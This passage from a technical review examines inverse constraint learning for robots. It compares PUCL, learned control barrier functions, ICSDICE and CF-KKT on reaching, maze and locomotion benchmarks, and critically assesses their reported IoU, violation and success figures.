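Peng and Billard's reaching tasks can't show whether PUCL learns the failure set or the tube. The policy sets the velocity of the arm's tip directly, so the tip can always avoid an obstacle it hasn't yet hit. The two sets are therefore the same, apart from the distance the tip covers in one time step. The speed-limit task doesn't distinguish the two sets either, because the arm can always choose a permitted velocity at the next step.

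The half-cheetah's policy, by contrast, controls the torque on each joint, and the constraint network's 18 inputs include velocities. A cheetah running toward the forbidden region x ≤ −3 can't stop instantly, so some states just outside that region belong to the tube. Peng and Billard measure IoU against the failure set, so they would count such states as errors if PUCL forbade them.

This effect on IoU can be large. Suppose the wall in the braking example is 10 m thick and the test points evenly cover approach speeds from 0 to 10 m/s. A network that perfectly learned the tube of the car with weaker brakes would have an IoU of only 0.75 with the failure set.

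Zhang and colleagues avoid this penalty in their maze tests, but the tests also don't show the difference between the two sets. Although their robot has momentum and its constraint network receives both position and velocity, they calculate IoU only for states with zero velocity. A robot at rest outside an obstacle can stay there, so the two sets are the same on those test points.

### Using the constraint for a new goal or robot

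Keeping the same robot and changing only the goal is the favorable case for reusing a learned constraint, because neither the failure set nor the tube depends on the goal. The cup task is therefore a reasonable use, since Peng and Billard moved the starts and goals but kept the arm. The main risk is that the new path enters an area where the network had no data.

A constraint learned from one robot may be too strict for another. Suppose a car that can brake at 10 m/s² uses the constraint learned from the car that brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, it would have to start slowing down 10 m from the wall, although it could safely wait until 5 m. Covering those 10 m would take 2 seconds instead of 1.5. The extra half second matters little here, but an oversized tube could also close a gap that the more agile robot could safely use.

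In the opposite direction, the constraint may be too loose. The stronger car's constraint permits 10 m/s at a distance of 6 m. If the weaker car braked as hard as it could from that state, it would first violate the constraint 4 m from the wall, at 8.9 m/s, when it could no longer avoid the crash. A robot that relied on the constraint function for warnings would be warned too late.

Qadri and colleagues point out that a constraint learned from a fully agile robot would still be enough for an ideal planner. Such a robot's tube equals the failure set, and a planner that avoids the failure set over the whole trajectory also avoids its own robot's tube.

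They also claim that a constraint from a moderately agile robot would make a less agile one too cautious, but their own assumptions imply otherwise. They assume that the less agile robot has the larger tube, which contains the other's. From any state outside its own tube, the less agile robot can stay outside that tube indefinitely. It then also stays outside the smaller one, so the constraint would not make it too cautious. The constraint could do so if neither tube contained the other, for example if one robot braked better and the other turned better.

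This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Anwar and colleagues that learned constraints transfer to robots with different bodies. But their rule, that the robot must stay out of x < −3, concerns only position. A network that learned only that boundary would have learned the failure set, which is the same for every body.

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning one constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two cars, the forbidden region would be the tube of the car with better brakes, so it would match the wall only as closely as the most agile robot allows. The combined constraint would also be more sensitive to errors, because if a single network missed part of the wall, every robot would be allowed to enter that part.

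*Knowledge Transfer Between Robots* (2026), a student project in Peng and Billard's group at EPFL that Peng helps supervise, aims to separate task constraints, such as not letting an object fall, from constraints specific to one robot's body, such as a maximum joint speed. The project description, published in May 2026, calls doing this automatically from demonstrations "an open and important problem". The plan is to use a 2D simulation with three types of drive.

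A tube may be harder to separate than these examples because it mixes both kinds of constraint in one region. The wall is part of the task, but the margin in front of it depends on the brakes. If the simulated robots can stop instantly, as in the reaching tasks, that margin won't appear.

### Training a barrier function on learned labels

The tube is useful for building a safety filter, which changes a robot's commands only when they would lead to danger. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a learned constraint for this purpose. Their filter relies on a control barrier function B, which is at least zero in a safe region and satisfies

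Ḃ(x, u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 for at least one available control u in every state x,

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At each moment, the filter picks the control closest to the one the robot wanted, among those that satisfy this condition. At the edge of the safe region B is zero, so the condition prevents B from falling any further and the robot stays inside.

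For the car in front of the wall, B = d − v²/(2b) works, where d is the distance to the wall. If the car brakes fully at the edge of the tube, B stays at zero until the car stops at the wall. The distance d alone doesn't work, because braking can't immediately change how fast d is shrinking. The filter therefore requires the tube, not just the failure set.

Yang and Sibai alternate between two steps. First, they train a constraint network to output +1 on states from simulated trajectories and −1 on the expert's states. Then they label new simulated states as unsafe if the network's output is at least δ, and train B on those labels. Unlike PUCL, the method requires the equations of motion. It also requires a reference controller that performs the task but ignores safety.

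The constraint network is another naive classifier. With Yang and Sibai's squared loss, the ideal output where there are P simulated states and D expert states is (P − D)/(P + D). With a δ of 0.6, a place therefore counts as unsafe when it has at least four simulated states for each expert state. The cutoff of 0.2 in Peng and Billard's first method gives the same ratio, but Yang and Sibai's loss compares numbers of states rather than shares of time.

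They tested the filter in four environments: a point robot that controls its velocity, an inverted pendulum, a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, and a quadrotor that must not hit the ground. The table compares barrier functions trained on the learned labels with ones trained on the true labels.

| Environment | Collision rate, learned labels | Collision rate, true labels | Success rate, learned labels | Success rate, true labels |
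|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai describe the performance with learned labels as comparable to that with true labels. That description is fair for the pendulum and roughly fair for the car, but the quadrotor crashed about 11 times as often with learned labels. Part of the gap came from a shortcut that trains B only in the last round and uses a grid search over the controls until then. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3% and its success rate rose to 87.6%, while training took about 25% longer. Two earlier methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations had quadrotor collision rates of 65.7% and 75.0%.

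The pendulum results are the clearest sign that the network learned a tube. In Yang and Sibai's plots, the network correctly labeled most states that are in the failure set or lead to it. The point robot can stop at once, so its tube is the obstacle itself. In that experiment, the network also marked distant free space as unsafe, because the experts had stayed near the obstacle.

The experts in these tests suited the method well because, in all four environments, they followed the same reference controller as the learner and used a barrier function to stay safe. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if an expert departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety, the learner may mark the safe states the expert skipped as unsafe. A human expert would probably depart from it often for such reasons.

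The results are also highly sensitive to δ. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for the point robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum. They recommend trying values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. As with PUCL's threshold, validating on safe demonstrations alone could detect a δ that makes the constraint too tight, but not one that makes it too loose.

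## Learning the constraint without executing unsafe trajectories

Both of Peng and Billard's methods learn from violations that the policy makes during training. This does no harm in a simulator, but without one, the user would have to let a real arm hit the cup. Training on a real arm could also take days, since training in Point-Obstacle ran for more than 2 million steps, which would take over two days at ten steps per second.

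A simulator only has to reproduce the robot's motion, not the unknown constraint. Building one is feasible for an arm on a table but much harder for medical treatment or driving in traffic, where Liu and colleagues consider it too risky to collect new experience by trial and error. Some newer methods still need such experience. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) trains a safe policy without fitting a constraint function, but its algorithm learns partly from its own policy's trajectories.

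### Learning from recorded violations

One alternative is to learn from existing recordings of violations. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) does this with a method called ICSDICE. The method uses two fixed sets of recordings, one from an expert who obeys the constraint and one from other policies that may break it, and runs no policy while it learns.

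ICSDICE looks for a "superior distribution", a weighting of the recorded steps that describes behavior with a higher return than the expert's. By the return argument, such behavior must break the constraint somewhere. In principle, the weighting can also join pieces of different recordings. Suppose one recording ends in the middle of the circle around the cup, and another starts there and reaches the goal. Neither is a complete trip that beats the expert, but together they make the 95 cm path.

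But weighting cannot add steps that are missing from the data, so the second set must include steps that enter the forbidden region and lead to a higher return. If every recording avoids the cup, no combination of them earns a higher return than an optimal expert, and the method does not detect the cup.

The amount of unsafe data can be large. In five locomotion tasks that Zhang and colleagues took from the ICSDICE benchmark, the second set has 200,000 steps, and between 23% and 74% of them are infeasible. That is roughly 45,000 to 148,000 violating steps per task. The mix matters too. According to Liu and colleagues, the proportions of expert, violating, and safe but inefficient trajectories strongly affect the result, which is also unstable and sensitive to the method's settings. (One of the survey's authors also worked on ICSDICE.)

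### A PU classifier for recorded risk

PU learning can also use recorded violations, but the published example reverses the classes, treating dangerous examples as positive. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2025) train a network to predict whether a robot will soon violate a known safety rule, such as not falling over. Each positive example pairs a state with a "skill", a code for a sequence of ten actions, where the recording shows a violation within those ten steps. All other pairs are unlabeled, because a robot that didn't fall may still have come close.

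Their loss, which comes from earlier PU research, is

λ L₁(P) + max(0, L₀(U) − λ L₀(P)),

where P is the set of known dangerous pairs, U the unlabeled set and λ the estimated share of dangerous pairs. L₁ is the average loss for calling a pair dangerous, and L₀ the average loss for calling it safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unlabeled pairs are really dangerous. L₀(U) treats all 1,000 as safe, and subtracting 0.1 × L₀(P) cancels the contribution of those 100 on average. Peng and Billard's first method corrects for the same kind of mislabeling after training, by lowering the cutoff.

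The cancellation requires the known dangerous pairs to resemble the hidden ones, which is doubtful here because the hidden ones are near misses and may look different from falls.

Zhang and Guo then use the network to choose safer skills while the robot learns online. In three of four simulated tasks, their method had the best ratio of reward to violations among the four methods compared. However, it isn't a substitute for PUCL, because it needs recordings with violations already labeled, and the robot still commits some violations during online learning.

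### Generating violations in a learned model

Zhang and colleagues avoid unsafe recordings altogether by generating violations in a learned model of the robot's motion. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), has six steps:

1. Fit a network to the demonstrations that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Fit a second network that estimates how much return the expert still collects from a given state.
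3. Take a window of 24 consecutive expert steps and make 64 altered versions by adding random noise to every action.
4. Run each altered version through the motion model, starting from the expert's state. Do the same with the expert's own actions.
5. Add up the discounted reward along each segment and the estimated return from its last state. Keep an altered segment if its total is higher than that of the expert's actions.
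6. Train the constraint function so that its average score over each kept segment exceeds a positive margin.

The scores use the opposite sign convention from PUCL's, so a value above zero means infeasible. In step 4, the expert's actions also go through the model, so a model error that affects both segments equally cancels out.

In the cup example, a window might begin just before the expert reaches the edge of the circle. Most random changes to the next actions would lengthen the trip, and the method would discard them. A few would shorten it by cutting through the circle, and the method would use those as infeasible examples without having to run them on a real arm.

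The motion model is the method's weak point. In the locomotion tasks, the changes to the segments are large, although Zhang and colleagues describe the altered segments as near the demonstrations. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. Even if the expert's action is 0, about 62% of the altered values fall outside the range, and the method clips them to the nearest limit. The model was trained only on the expert's actions, so its predictions for such different actions are extrapolations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the model as a limitation.

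### What the demonstrations add

The generated segments alone can't determine how large the forbidden region should be, so CF-KKT adds a second loss that draws on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker optimality conditions and is evaluated only on the demonstrations.

If a small change to the expert's action would have earned more reward, the loss treats the constraint as the reason the expert didn't make it, so the score should rise in the direction of that change. At the edge of the circle, for example, moving inward would shorten the path, so the score should rise toward the cup. Three smaller terms penalize demonstrated states that score as infeasible, an active constraint where the expert isn't at the limit, and scores far from zero. The last term favors boundaries close to the demonstrations, which suits an expert who follows the edge of an obstacle but not one who keeps well away from it.

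The true KKT conditions link all the steps of a trajectory, but CF-KKT treats each step separately because training with the true conditions produced infinite or undefined losses in two locomotion tasks and collapsed the reward in the others.

When the user knows the form of the constraint, the optimality conditions can be enough to learn it without generated segments. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a wall at x = −3 and one expert trajectory per robot. An integer program placed the wall at −2.98 for the half-cheetah and at −2.05 for the ant, almost a full unit too tight. ICSDICE, given the same form and additional suboptimal data, placed it at −1.23 for the half-cheetah and at −3.99 for the ant.

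They also trained CF-KKT's network with each loss alone. With only the generated segments, it classified every step in the benchmark's second data set as infeasible, in all five locomotion tasks. With only the optimality conditions, it accepted too many steps in four of the five. For the ant with a speed limit, it accepted 99% of the steps, although only 77% were feasible.

### Averaging over a segment

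PUCL selects individual states as infeasible examples. CF-KKT instead raises the average score over a kept segment, which gives every state in it the same upward push until the average reaches the margin.

Suppose the straight path past the cup were a kept segment. Only six of its 20 states are infeasible, but training would push the classifier equally hard to label the other 14 infeasible. The loss on the demonstrations would counteract this at the start and goal, but less reliably at states the expert never visited. With a suitable threshold, PUCL selects exactly the six infeasible states. Averaging, however, needs no distance threshold, and it works well if most states in the kept segments are infeasible.

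In the locomotion tasks, most of them were. The table shows how often the states in kept segments broke the true rule, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Segments with a violation | All states infeasible | First state infeasible | Last state infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 100% | 85% | 87% | 81% |
| Ant, joint limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 92% | 75% | 8% | 72% |
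| Walker, speed limit | 100% | 97% | 100% | 95% |
| Half-cheetah, wall | 95% | 87% | 0% | 83% |

The third column gives the share of states, not of segments. Changing the action can break a speed limit almost immediately, while the hopper's foot angle takes longer to respond.

These figures come from applying the true rule to states that the motion model predicted, so they don't show that a real robot would have reached those states. The half-cheetah's figures are a little suspicious because, on average, only about three of its 24 states are feasible, even though every segment starts on the permitted side of the wall. Either the kept segments start right next to the wall, or the model overestimates how far the robot can move in a few steps.

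The last column also shows that the method departs from its own theory. Under Lemma 1, a segment that ends in the forbidden region has a value of minus infinity, so the exact rule would have discarded most of these segments, including every one for the ant with the joint limit. CF-KKT keeps them because its value network, trained only on safe states, assigns ordinary values to forbidden ones. This error is useful here, but it means that these measurements support the selection rule more than the lemma does.

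There are no such figures for the mazes, which are more like the cup example.

### Results in the mazes

The maze tests used a point robot with momentum and four differently shaped forbidden regions. CF-KKT received about 30,000 expert steps per maze, compared with 1,050 in Peng and Billard's Point-Obstacle. ICSDICE and SMODICE (an imitation method modified to produce a constraint) also received 7,000 steps that could include violations.

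CF-KKT had a mean IoU of 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE. The violation rates in the table are for a planner that used each constraint to find a path to the goal.

| Maze | IoU, ICSDICE | IoU, CF-KKT | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Violations, true constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.28 | 0.59 | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.72 | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
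| Disk | 0.43 | 0.82 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Zigzag | 0.40 | 0.70 | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

The learned constraint was most accurate on Disk, but Disk also had the largest increase in violations compared with using the true constraint. A short path follows the boundary, so even a small error there can put many steps on the wrong side.

The IoU test measures location and shape but not size, because it fixes every predicted region at 15% of the grid instead of using the method's usual cutoff of zero. For Disk, 15% was reasonably close to the true size, since an IoU of 0.815 is possible only if the true region covers between 12% and 18% of the grid. But a user wouldn't know the right percentage, and choosing it is much like choosing PUCL's distance threshold.

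At least one copy of the paper reports that CF-KKT reached 0 of 20 goals in Obstacle. This is probably an error, because Zhang and colleagues describe its goal-reaching as comparable to that of ICSDICE, which reached 18.7 on average. CF-KKT's return was also −55.6, slightly better than the −58.2 with the true constraint. That return doesn't prove the robot reached the goals, though, because the reward depends mostly on distance from the goal, and a robot that always stopped just short would earn about as much. In Wide and Zigzag, CF-KKT reached 17.7 and 18.7 goals out of 20.

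### Results in locomotion

The locomotion tests trained a policy on recorded steps that the learned constraint accepted, then counted violations in 1,000-step episodes. The last two columns of the table show the share of the second data set that is truly feasible and the share that CF-KKT's constraint accepts.

| Task | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Truly feasible | Accepted by CF-KKT |
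|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, joint limit | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, wall | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in all five tasks, though the improvement on the half-cheetah is small compared with the variation between the ten runs and could be due to chance. It also earned a higher return in two tasks, the ant with the joint limit and the hopper. For the walker, SMODICE had only 37.6 violations but a much lower return.

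CF-KKT's constraint was too strict in every task. For the hopper, it must have rejected at least 47% of the feasible steps. It also ranked steps poorly in some tasks. Given a random feasible step and a random infeasible one, it scored the infeasible step higher 99% of the time for the half-cheetah, but only about 60% of the time for the hopper and 62% for the ant with the joint limit, compared with 50% for guessing.

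Low violation counts are therefore weaker evidence of an accurate constraint than they appear. A filter that rejected most of the second data set and kept the expert's steps could also produce a fairly safe policy, because the policy would mainly imitate the expert. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a control policy trained the same way on the expert's steps alone.

These policies were also trained with unsafe data. CF-KKT learned its constraint only from the expert's steps, but its policy was then trained on both data sets, as was ICSDICE's. In the mazes, CF-KKT used no violating data at either stage.

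The method still requires a known reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward with a network trained to predict it, violations rose in all five tasks, from 15.3 to 89.4 for the ant with the joint limit and from 54.3 to 133.5 for the half-cheetah. Both resulting counts are higher than ICSDICE's. Also training the network to match the reward's gradients brought violations back down, but a user who doesn't know the reward doesn't have those gradients.

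### The missing comparison with PU learning

None of the baselines is a PU method. The closest is a variant of CF-KKT without the optimality conditions, which trains the constraint function to score demonstrations as feasible and generated segments as infeasible. Across the five tasks, it classified 1% to 15% of the second data set as feasible, far less than the 26% to 77% that was feasible. Without the term that keeps the demonstrations' scores near zero, it classified 6% to 45% as feasible.

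PUCL might do better than this variant because it selects individual states and leaves the doubtful ones out of training. It could also run its policies inside a learned motion model instead of a simulator, so it would not need real violations. But the model would have to be accurate over whole trajectories, while CF-KKT needs it to be accurate for only 24 steps at a time. No published work seems to have tested this combination.
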